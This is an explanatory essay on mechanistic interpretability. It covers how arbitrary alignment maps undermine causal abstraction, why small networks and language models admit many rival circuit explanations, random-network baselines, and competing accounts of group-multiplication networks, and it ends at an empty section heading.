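If researchers may translate a network's states into an algorithm's states however they like, the translation itself can perform the computation they attribute to the network. Philosophers met this problem in the 1980s, when asking what makes a physical object a computer. In 1988 Putnam proved that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states according to rules. In 1992 John Searle claimed that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar. Shagrir observes that such claims threaten the idea that running the right computation is enough for having a mind, because a rock would be running it too.

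Putnam's proof uses a simple trick. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is never in exactly the same state twice, so we can call its states over four seconds r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define "A" as "r₁ or r₃" and "B" as "r₂ or r₄", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B, but only because of how we defined A and B.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argued that the proof fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. Putnam's rock matches one run of the automaton, whereas a real computer would also have followed the automaton's rules if its input had been different. Chalmers therefore required the computation's state to consist of several parts, each matching a separate part of the object, with the same causal relations between them. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with the weaker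 claim that, over a limited time, every open system implements the particular sequence of states an automaton goes through as it runs a program. That claim may matter for theories of the mind, but people who want to explain a network usually want to know what it would have done with different input, so Chalmers's requirement suits them.

Causal abstraction seems to meet this requirement because it gives each of the algorithm's variables its own part of the network and tests the match by intervening. But allowing the alignment map to be any reversible function makes it possible to avoid the requirement.

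### A map that does the computing

Take a network that receives two digits, a and b, each 0 or 1, and repeats the first. Its hidden layer has two units, with activations h₁ = a and h₂ = b, and it answers 1 if h₁ is above 0.5. The second unit affects nothing. Here is a roundabout algorithm for the same task:

1. V is 1 if a and b differ, and 0 if they match.
2. The answer is 1 if V and b differ, and 0 if they match.

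This always gives the right answer, but the network never compares its two digits. One possible alignment map leaves h₂ unchanged and replaces h₁ with 1 − h₁ whenever h₂ is above 0.5. Applying the map twice restores the original activations, so the map is reversible.

| a, b | h₁, h₂ | After the map | V | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
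| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first coordinate after the map always equals V, and it also passes the intervention test. Suppose the base input is 1, 1 and the source input is 1, 0. In the algorithm, copying V from the source changes it from 0 to 1, which matches b, so the answer becomes 0. In the network, copying the first mapped coordinate from the source changes the mapped coordinates from 0, 1 to 1, 1. Reversing the map gives activations of 0, 1, and the network answers 0. The map compares the digits, and reversing it undoes the comparison. The algorithm and the network agree in this way on all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, so the interchange intervention accuracy is perfect.

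No linear map could do this. Let the base input be 0, 0, and suppose copying from the source 1, 0 raises h₁ by p, while copying from 0, 1 raises it by q. With a linear map, copying from 1, 1 must then raise it by p + q. The algorithm requires the answers 1, 1 and 0 for these three sources, so p and q must each be above 0.5 while their sum is not, which is impossible.

### The theorem

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* generalises this trick to any algorithm that solves the network's task. The theorem has five assumptions:

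1. One could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts, and of digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some set of activations that would make the rest of the network give it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
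5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption looks the most doubtful, since units that turn negative totals into zero can discard information. But the paper proves that transformers with random starting weights satisfy it with probability 1 if their numbers have unlimited precision. The third assumption can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, but apparently seldom does.

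The proof builds the map one layer at a time. The inputs and permitted interventions can produce only countably many activation patterns, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so every pattern can have its own code number. The map puts such a code in every new coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the entire pattern, so a lookup table can give the value of any of the algorithm's variables from any single coordinate.

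Next, suppose that someone copies the coordinate for V from a source run. That coordinate now identifies the source, while the spare coordinate still identifies the base. Ordinarily no input would produce this mixture, so we can choose which activations the map translates it back into. The two coordinates together determine the algorithm's answer. By the third assumption, some pattern of activations makes the rest of the network give that answer, and because networks are continuous, infinitely many nearby patterns do too. The map can therefore assign a different pattern to each mixture and remain reversible. Later layers lose no information, so the same construction works there.

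The map computes the algorithm's answer and then selects activations that will produce it. The fifth assumption is needed only for runs without interventions. In those runs, translating the activations and translating them back changes nothing, so the network must produce the correct output on its own.

### Trying it on trained and untrained networks

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it. In the same paper, the researchers therefore repeated the experiments on networks that compare pairs, using three kinds of map. The simplest uses the units as they are, the second rotates them, and the third is itself a reversible neural network of up to ten layers. The researchers trained the maps on 1.28 million interventions and tested them on 10,000 new ones.

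With rotations, the match to the three-step algorithm again became much worse deeper in the network, this time in the third layer. With the most flexible maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Where the comparison appeared to happen therefore depended on the choice of map. Flexible maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

Another experiment used networks trained to follow known algorithms. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the first two pairs both match or the last two both match. One algorithm checks these two conditions separately, then checks whether either is true. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one of the outer pairs does, then checks whether both conditions are true. The researchers trained one network to follow each algorithm. From the second layer on, when the maps were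 rotations, the first network scored perfectly on its own algorithm and about 0.75 on the other, while the second scored perfectly on its own and about 0.65 on the other. With flexible maps, the differences almost disappeared.

This is the most damaging result, because the flexible maps did not distinguish the right algorithm from a wrong one even on fresh test inputs. It also seems to favour rotations. But the researchers had trained each network to store the variables in particular units, which guaranteed that a simple map would work. An ordinarily trained network might store them differently.

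The researchers also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the name before "gave" is the first or the second of the two. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size when the models' weights were still random. The maps also matched it to the two small trained models, though less accurately.

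Random models can follow an algorithm perfectly even though they can't do the task and so break the theorem's fifth assumption. The test scores only runs in which the researchers copied something from another sentence, and in those runs the map can presumably supply the answer.

After about 3,000 training steps, the 410-million-weight model started to get the sentences right. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. Maps of one or two layers scored that well only later, and rotations came close only at the end of training. Training seems to make the relevant information easier to reach, which the eight-layer map's score alone would not show.

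### Maps that nobody could find

Flexible maps and rotations both scored about 50% at matching the network that compares pairs to an algorithm that carries the first object forward unchanged. The researchers checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations, so the network had apparently kept the information. But inputs that agreed on which pairs matched could have extremely similar activations. In the third layer, the closest such inputs were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest inputs that disagreed, so a map would have to magnify tiny differences to recover the first object. The flexible map could memorise 1,000 training examples, scoring over 99% on them, but it never passed 55% with the full set and so could not memorise the enormous table that the proof calls for.

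In another case, the researchers repeated their main test on five versions of the 410-million-weight language model, each trained from a different random starting point. One of the five learned the task, yet no map they trained matched it to the algorithm. They suspect they had not tuned the map's training well enough. Training these maps is also unpredictable. In one run, the error stayed level for about 2,000 steps and then suddenly dropped, much as in grokking.

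The choice of names mattered more. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new, but their names could also appear in the training sentences. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, flexible maps still scored perfectly and rotations did reasonably well. A map can apparently memorise what to do with "Juana" and "Kristi" in any model, but it can handle unfamiliar names only if the model itself has learned to treat names alike.

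### Should we allow only linear maps?

The obvious response is to forbid the flexible maps and allow only linear ones. A decent argument for this is that each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, so it can easily use information that a linear map can isolate. Researchers have found linear representations of variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and much else. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* adds that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model.

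Researchers have found examples in smaller networks, however. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks used a vector's direction to store which symbol occurred and its size to store the symbol's position. If the same symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no rotation can give them separate coordinates. Larger models place the days of the week around a circle. Some researchers count that as non-linear, while others call it a two-dimensional linear feature.

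This leaves researchers with what the paper calls the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network really uses, but if they allow any map, they will find variables that it doesn't use. They also can't easily use the test to decide whether representations are linear, because they have to assume an answer in order to choose the map. In the Pythia experiment, the scores for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's ability, which suggests that the relevant representation was linear. The researchers found this inference tempting but could not justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may have learned part of the task.

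A linear map can't compare two digits, but it can connect features the network keeps separate. The parasite features that Sutter and colleagues found in 2026 work like this. In Llama, they took the direction that separates sums that carry a one from sums that don't, and used it to change the model's answers by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would require. They also used a feature for whether a sentence was about food or entertainment to control the sentiment a model expressed.

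They suggest looking at the geometry of the result as well as the score. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. In ordinary agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs, the two directions could line up, and each sentence already lay in the region that produced its own verb. A right angle is a useful warning sign, though unrelated directions need not be exactly at right angles.

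### Charging for the map

Another possibility is to allow any map but penalise complicated ones. Researchers had the same argument earlier about probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task itself instead of revealing what a network represents. They proposed testing whether a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe it. None won general agreement.

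It would make more sense to count the map as part of the explanation than to penalise the map alone, because the map for the network that repeats a digit takes only one line to describe. "It compares the digits, then compares the result with b, under this map" is longer than "it repeats a" and predicts nothing extra, so the minimum description length principle would favour the second account, which is the right one. The result would still depend on the language used to write the map, and in a large network nobody may have thought of the shorter account.

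Some philosophers would rather rule out maps that connect the algorithm to states that don't represent anything. Doing so requires an account of representation that does not depend on the map. If a state represents sameness because it plays the role of B₁ in the three-step algorithm, then a contrived map that assigns that role to some strange state also makes that state represent sameness. An interventionist like Woodward has no obvious grounds for requiring the states to be "natural" in some deeper sense, since the contrived map already gives correct answers to what-if questions about the algorithm.

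*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) narrows the choice of maps but does not settle it. It uses constructive abstractions, which have a block for each variable, because agreement under interventions does not show where in the network a variable is. This helps if something independent of the algorithm fixes the blocks. Otherwise the theorem's map can supply them, since it gives every variable a separate coordinate.

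*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also recommends separate blocks, as well as interventions on several variables at once and penalties for maps that implicitly assume away a causal influence. It acknowledges that these measures reduce the problem but do not remove it, and it leaves open which valid abstractions are good explanations. The theorem's proof already covers interventions on several variables at once, so adding them would not avoid the theorem.

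### Predicting what happens next

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* keeps its broad definition of implementation and accepts what the theorem implies. It treats the proof as a recipe for controlling a network as if it ran any algorithm that solves its task. That seems to be enough if we want to explain only a fixed set of behaviours in one network at one time. But we almost always also want to predict, from the small sample of behaviour we have seen, how the network will handle new inputs or what it will learn from further training. On this account, an algorithm explains a network well if it helps us make those predictions.

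The network that repeats a digit shows why further training matters. The false algorithm has a perfect score, and the network has only four possible inputs, so the algorithm can't fail on a new one. But it leads us to the wrong prediction about further training. If the network computed whether its digits differ, we would expect it to learn to report this after a small adjustment to its last step. It can't learn this, because no weighted sum of a and b is above a threshold for (0, 1) and (1, 0) but below it for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

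There is some evidence that causal variables do help with prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when language models would answer correctly after the kind of input changed. They used five tasks, including completing sentences about two people and answering general-knowledge questions. In another task, the model judges whether an item's price lies between two limits. The proposed algorithm compares the price with each limit, then checks whether it satisfies both. The researchers might change the input by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, which shouldn't affect the answer but does make models less accurate.

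Their best method, counterfactual simulation, goes like this:

1. Use distributed alignment search on familiar inputs to find the activations V that carry one of the algorithm's variables.
2. Run the model on a new input, and record its answer Y and the value of V.
3. Insert that value of V into runs on familiar inputs that the model got right.
4. Average the probability that these runs now give the answer Y.

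If B stands for everything in the activations apart from V, the average estimates

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)].

A high value means that V is enough to produce the model's answer whatever the background. This suggests that the model is using its usual method on the new input, so its answer is probably right. A low value suggests that the model produced the answer in some other way.

Huang and colleagues compared causal methods with the model's own confidence and with probes that ignore causal roles. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked correct answers above wrong ones. The causal methods did about as well as confidence or slightly better on familiar kinds of input, and clearly better on altered inputs, where counterfactual simulation improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

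A map built by memorising inputs would be unlikely to succeed in this way. The prediction is still limited, because the method estimates whether an answer is right but not which mistake a model will make. Huang and colleagues also used only linear maps and only algorithms that other researchers had already checked. They did not try a contrived map or a wrong algorithm, so we don't know how much worse either would have done.

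## Small networks with many explanations that fit

Even with simple alignment maps, several explanations of a network may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for such explanations in small networks and asked whether explanations are identifiable. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle settle its value. Two numbers are not identifiable from their sum alone, for example, because 3 and 7 have the same sum as 4 and 6. An explanation of a network is identifiable if no other explanation can meet the standards researchers have set.

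Two explanations can both be right if they answer different questions or describe a network at different levels. Méloux and colleagues therefore call explanations incompatible only if they address the same behaviour in the same terms but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They note that researchers usually write about "the curve circuit" or "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one.

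### Searching a tiny network

Their main example is a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), for which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it in both of the orders that researchers use:

1. Circuit first. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept the parts that always gave the right answer. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "both inputs are 1", wherever its activations allowed.
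2. Algorithm first. They wrote down ways of building XOR from simpler gates, tried placing the gates in different groups of neurons, and kept the placements that passed every interchange intervention.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in all. The second search covered only two algorithms and found 159 perfect placements.

An even smaller network, with inputs a and b, helps explain why there are so many interpretations:

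h₁ = max(0, 2 − a − b)
h₂ = max(0, 3 − 2a − 2b)
output = 3h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we treat activations above 0.5 as true for h₁ and above 2 as true for h₂, then h₁ could stand for "not both" and h₂ for "neither". The answer is then 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false. But if we move the cut-offs to 1.5 for h₁ and 0.5 for h₂, the neurons swap roles and the interpretation still fits the whole table. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one of their circuits. In 12 of them, one neuron stands for "not both" and another for "neither", and in the other 12 the roles are swapped.

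Interventions can show which interpretation of the small network is right. Suppose exactly one input is 1. Copying h₁ from a run where both inputs are 0 raises it from 1 to 2 and the output from 1 to 4, which still counts as a 1. The first interpretation predicts this, since "not both" is true in both runs. The second wrongly predicts 0, because h₁ would now indicate "neither". The first interpretation passes every test of this kind, while the second fails whenever the copying changes an activation.

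The circuit-first search did not include interventions, so its very large totals mainly show how weak its tests are. A circuit that gives the right answers by itself may also not be what the whole network relies on. In another XOR network, the circuit-first search found 114,230 interpretations, whereas the algorithm-first search tried 56 formulas and found only 12 placements, which used four of the formulas. Some of these placements are duplicates. For example, one formula amounts to "not both, and at least one" and another to "neither 'both' nor 'neither'", but they use the same neurons and differ only in whether a 1 means yes or no. Removing such duplicates leaves six placements, which still differ in which of two neurons checks for at least one 1. Some of them include that check twice. The explanation is therefore not unique, but there are far fewer serious alternatives than the circuit-first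 search counted.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone.

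### Stricter standards for circuits

Researchers who study larger networks usually ask more of a circuit than correct answers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to". They judged it by three standards:

- A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole network when researchers replace the output of everything else with a neutral value.
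- It is complete if it leaves out nothing that the network uses for the task. To test this, researchers remove the same parts from the circuit and from the whole network, and check that both get worse by the same amount.
- It is minimal if every part matters, at least once certain other parts are gone.

The last condition allows for backups. Four of the circuit's attention heads, the components that move information between words, help stop the model from repeating "John". With any three of them removed, the circuit still favoured "Mary" by 0.43 to 1.01 points. Removing all four reduced this to 0.24.

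These standards can rule out some rival explanations. In the earlier example of two neurons carrying copies of the same signal, either neuron alone is a faithful circuit. But neither is complete, because removing that neuron breaks the circuit without harming the whole network. Only the two together meet all three standards.

A circuit's score also depends on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that this choice mattered a great deal for a circuit with 67 attention heads. The circuit seemed to explain nothing when the researchers replaced the other heads' outputs with averages from ordinary text, because the model's preference for the right answer fell from 1.13 to −0.79.

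Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar standards into statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the whole network are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remainder's scores are still statistically related to the original network's scores. The minimality test adds a random path to the circuit and checks that removing any of the circuit's own connections has a larger effect than removing one from that path.

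Two circuits built into networks by hand passed all three tests. The four discovered in trained networks did worse. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed two tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed one. Two circuits passed none: the one for Mary and John, and one that completes a phrase such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the Mary and John circuit and 50% from the year circuit without making them less faithful. Both circuits still captured something real, since they were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole network.

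Passing the equivalence and independence tests is weaker evidence for a circuit than it sounds. A circuit passes if the data do not refute it, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. The tests also evaluate one circuit at a time, so two competing circuits could both pass.

### Do language models have rival circuits too?

Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, but researchers can look for circuits repeatedly and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The models had to continue a sequence of words that had occurred earlier in the text, and the researchers varied how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found with rare words generally worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the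 connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers concluded that their method picks more or less arbitrarily from a set of interchangeable circuits. They also tested whether the method could detect a real difference by training small networks to switch between two rules, and it could.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method instead of the words and reached a less reassuring conclusion. Mahale searched for the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all based on published work, and 7,561 of them yielded a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and their behaviour agreed hardly more often than chance. Mahale also turned each circuit into the sort of statement a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The statements differed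 in 73% of pairs. The most common one attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the next most common to the late layers.

Some of this disagreement arose because many circuits were very small. About a third had only ten of the 32,491 connections, probably too few to do the task. All the disagreement came from circuits with fewer than 2,000 connections, but the statements were so coarse that even random circuits with 1,000 or more connections all led to the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, 27% of pairs still disagreed about which layers mattered, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the circuits contain some information, but two auditors who used different settings could easily contradict each other.

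Individual neurons can also be interchangeable. Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* For example, the model has to identify "Simba" before it can answer "Scar" to a question about *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step usually changed the model's preferred answer to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of these neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz noticed that pattern only after looking at some of the results.

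### What this means for a unique explanation

These findings count against Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that each network has a single implicit explanation. They also weaken the argument from miracles, because an explanation's success is hardly miraculous if many incompatible ones succeed equally well. One of the two main ways to defend the claim is to show that the rivals are equivalent, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for their circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* takes this approach further by comparing whole families of circuits, so that differences within a family no longer matter.

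The other option is to add a standard that selects one of the rival explanations. Simplicity, the obvious candidate, did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. They also doubt that we should reject a completely different account because it involves one more neuron. Interventions did better in the small XOR network, but there we could try all of them.

One could also stop requiring that an explanation be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which are based on different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Physicists can use whichever is more convenient, and an engineer who only wants to predict or control a network might do the same with explanations of it.

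### Explanation as statistical inference

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, much like a poll's estimate of support for a party. Researchers first make three choices: which questions the explanation must answer about the network and how much each counts, what kinds of explanation are admissible, and how to measure error. The error of an explanation e is then

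L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The best explanation is the admissible one with the lowest error, and the task is identifiable if only one has it. Interchange intervention accuracy fits this scheme exactly. The questions are what the network would do after each interchange, the admissible explanations are the ways of aligning an algorithm with the network, and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

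If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the paper recommends reporting all of them, not just the one the method found. It also recommends reporting a measure of uncertainty, since researchers test only a sample of inputs and interventions. A low error is not enough to favour one explanation if others do equally well. If the error is high, there may be no good explanation among the admissible ones.

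Adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that answer all of them perfectly. This is why interventions left only one account of the two neurons that carry copies of the same signal. It is a good reply to people who think rival explanations make the subject hopeless, and it also applies to people who believe in one true algorithm, because they need evidence that singles it out.

But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the competing explanations. Researchers can also choose which explanations are admissible so that the one they prefer is selected. The proposal does not prevent this, but it requires them to state their choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

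### Finding explanations in random networks

The paper's title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found areas that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many parts of the brain that some were bound to look significant by chance, and had not corrected for this. The equivalent check in interpretability is to apply a method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

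*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this check on probes trained to tell whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT. The researchers compared the trained model with B = 100 random versions and calculated

p = (1 + number of random versions that scored at least as well) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random weights would rarely do as well. Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat guessing, but they weren't statistically distinguishable from probes on the random versions at any layer. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than those of the random versions.

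The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the embeddings and some survives a pass through random layers. In a test of whether a Pythia model represents where places are, a probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, compared with about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The last trained layers did significantly better than random ones, so training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

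Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. This is less of a problem, because a network that computes XOR by luck still computes it somehow. What a comparison with a random network shows depends on the claim being tested. An untrained model that scores as well as a trained one is strong evidence against the claim that the trained model learned something.

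Comparisons with random neurons can also be too easy to beat. Yavuz chose 12 neurons that seemed to help a model name capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from other capital-city questions made almost no difference. The model relied on a roughly constant signal from these neurons, which apparently carried nothing specific to any particular city.

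### From evidence to mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, think that researchers often move too quickly from a result like this to a claim about a mechanism. They propose five principles, drawing on neuroscience:

1. Treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis. Scientists could still read information about a task from activity in the prefrontal cortex after excluding every neuron that individually responded to it.
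2. Distinguish information that is present from information the system uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song, but birds with permanent damage there recover. The sudden change had apparently disturbed other regions.
4. Work out how the parts depend on one another. When researchers briefly silenced a motor-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not, which suggests that each side can restore the other.
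5. Look for what stays the same under different conditions, and reconsider the choice of parts in that light.

They add that every step depends on how researchers take their measurements. The principles do not specify how much evidence is enough at any step, so researchers cannot choose between rival explanations using the principles alone. The last principle is still useful here, because what the rival explanations have in common may be a better explanation than any one of them. The connections that most of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits shared are an example.

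### Purpose and precision

*Dmitry's Koan* (Vaintrob, 2025) uses two extremes to show why the scale of precision matters. At one extreme, a table of which words tend to follow each sequence of two or three words accounts for most of a large language model's improvement over random weights, but nobody would say that the table explains the model. At the other, an explanation would have to cover every bit of noise left over from training.

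It is hard to say where to stop in between. For example, a model may have memorised a quotation from obscure fan fiction that appears on several websites. The circuit responsible improves its predictions, even on new text, but an account of how the model handles language could reasonably leave it out. Vaintrob suggests making the level of precision explicit by running the same experiment on worse versions of the model, such as copies saved earlier in training. A proposed circuit that is already present when the model's loss is still high belongs in a coarse account, while one that appears only near the end of training may belong only in a finer one.

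A good explanation depends on what someone wants to know and how precisely. Once that is settled, the researcher can't choose the answer, just as a traveller can't choose the distance from London to Edinburgh after deciding whether to go by road or by air. In the small XOR network, the way h₁ and h₂ affect the output under interchange interventions rules out the second interpretation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly calls explanation "an objective inference problem" once researchers have fixed the three choices.

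Explanations are arbitrary when people ask the same question and get different answers because of settings unrelated to it. This would happen to Mahale's auditors if one reported early layers and the other late layers. Asking a more precise question sometimes solves the problem. An account of either neuron is enough to predict what the network with two copies of a signal will do, but switching the behaviour off requires knowing about both.

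## Rival explanations of group-multiplication networks, judged by proofs

In 2023, two research teams trained the same kind of small network on group multiplication and reached different explanations of how it worked. Each team supported its explanation with experiments. Another team later compared these two explanations, and one of its own, by how much each helped it prove about the network's accuracy.

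The task was to multiply members of a group. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two members to give a member of the same set. The rule must satisfy (ab)c = a(bc), one member must leave every member unchanged when combined with it, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, so the adding network performed a special case of this task.

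The ways of shuffling three cards form another group. Let y swap the cards in places 1 and 2, let x swap those in places 2 and 3, and let xy mean y followed by x. Under xy, the card in place 1 moves to place 2 and then to place 3. Under yx, it first stays in place 1 and then moves to place 2. So the order of the swaps matters, unlike the order of numbers in addition. Three cards have six shuffles, counting the one that moves nothing, and five cards have 120.

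The teams mainly studied networks that received two shuffles of five cards, x and y, each represented by an arbitrary symbol, and had to pick out their product from the 120 possible shuffles. These networks have one layer of neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, replaces a negative total with zero, and uses the result to raise or lower the scores of the 120 candidates.

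### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the algorithm that Nanda's team had found for modular addition. They relied on representations, which give each member of a group a matrix in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. For three cards, imagine the places as corners of an equilateral triangle. Every shuffle is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, and a 2 × 2 matrix ρ(x) describes it. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

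1. Look up ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(xy).
3. For each candidate z, multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of z, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, the trace, is the candidate's score.

If z is the right answer, its inverse undoes xy and the trace is 2. Otherwise, the result is a reflection or a rotation by a third of a turn, with a trace of 0 or −1 respectively. With five cards, the corresponding matrices are 4 × 4.

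Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations accounted for nearly all of their main network's embeddings and 84.8% of the variance in its scores. One was the 4 × 4 representation, and the other recorded only whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. Keeping only the part of the scores that these predicted reduced the loss by 70%. The neurons' activations contained terms that matched ρ(x), ρ(y) and ρ(xy). Removing the 4 × 4 version of ρ(xy) raised the loss from almost nothing to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing ρ(x) and ρ(y) made no difference. But ρ(xy) accounted for only 11% of the variance in the relevant neurons, and nobody had shown how the neurons multiplied matrices.

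Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the even-or-odd case, where each matrix is a single number. They found that the numbers a neuron adds take only a few distinct values, and that each value depends on which of the group's cosets the shuffle belongs to. The shuffles that leave card 1 in place form a subgroup, a smaller group within the group. Following each of them with the same extra shuffle gives a coset, such as all the shuffles that send card 1 to place 3.

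A neuron can use cosets to test whether xy sends card 1 to place 3. For example, it could assign the values 1, 0 and −1 to places 1, 2 and 3. It then takes the value of the place whose card x moves to place 3, and subtracts the value of the place to which y sends card 1. The result is 0 exactly when xy sends card 1 to place 3. In the earlier example, y sends card 1 to place 2 and x moves the card in place 2 to place 3, so the result is 0. If x swapped places 1 and 3 instead, the result would be 1 − 0 = 1, and the neuron would be active and count against every candidate that sends card 1 to place 3. With enough neurons for other cards and places, the right answer is the only candidate with no active neuron counting against it.

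Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards. In 126 of them, removing every neuron that didn't fit the coset pattern left the accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of only the numbers that depend on x reduced accuracy from 99.99% to 0, but reversing both sets of numbers did not, since they still cancelled. Another test replaced each neuron's cut-off at zero with the absolute value. A neuron normally outputs zero when its numbers cancel or their total is negative. With the absolute value, it outputs zero only when they cancel, so it should work better. The average loss did fall, from about 2 in a million to almost zero, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

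The two accounts are hard to distinguish by the scores alone. In the 4 × 4 representation, the trace equals the number of cards that xy and z send to the same place, minus 1. A network that only counts these cards therefore produces scores that look like traces. The teams disagreed about what happens inside the neurons and which neurons belong together. The shuffles of five cards have 156 subgroups but only seven basic representations, so sorting neurons by subgroup gives different circuits from sorting them by representation.

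### How the neurons combine

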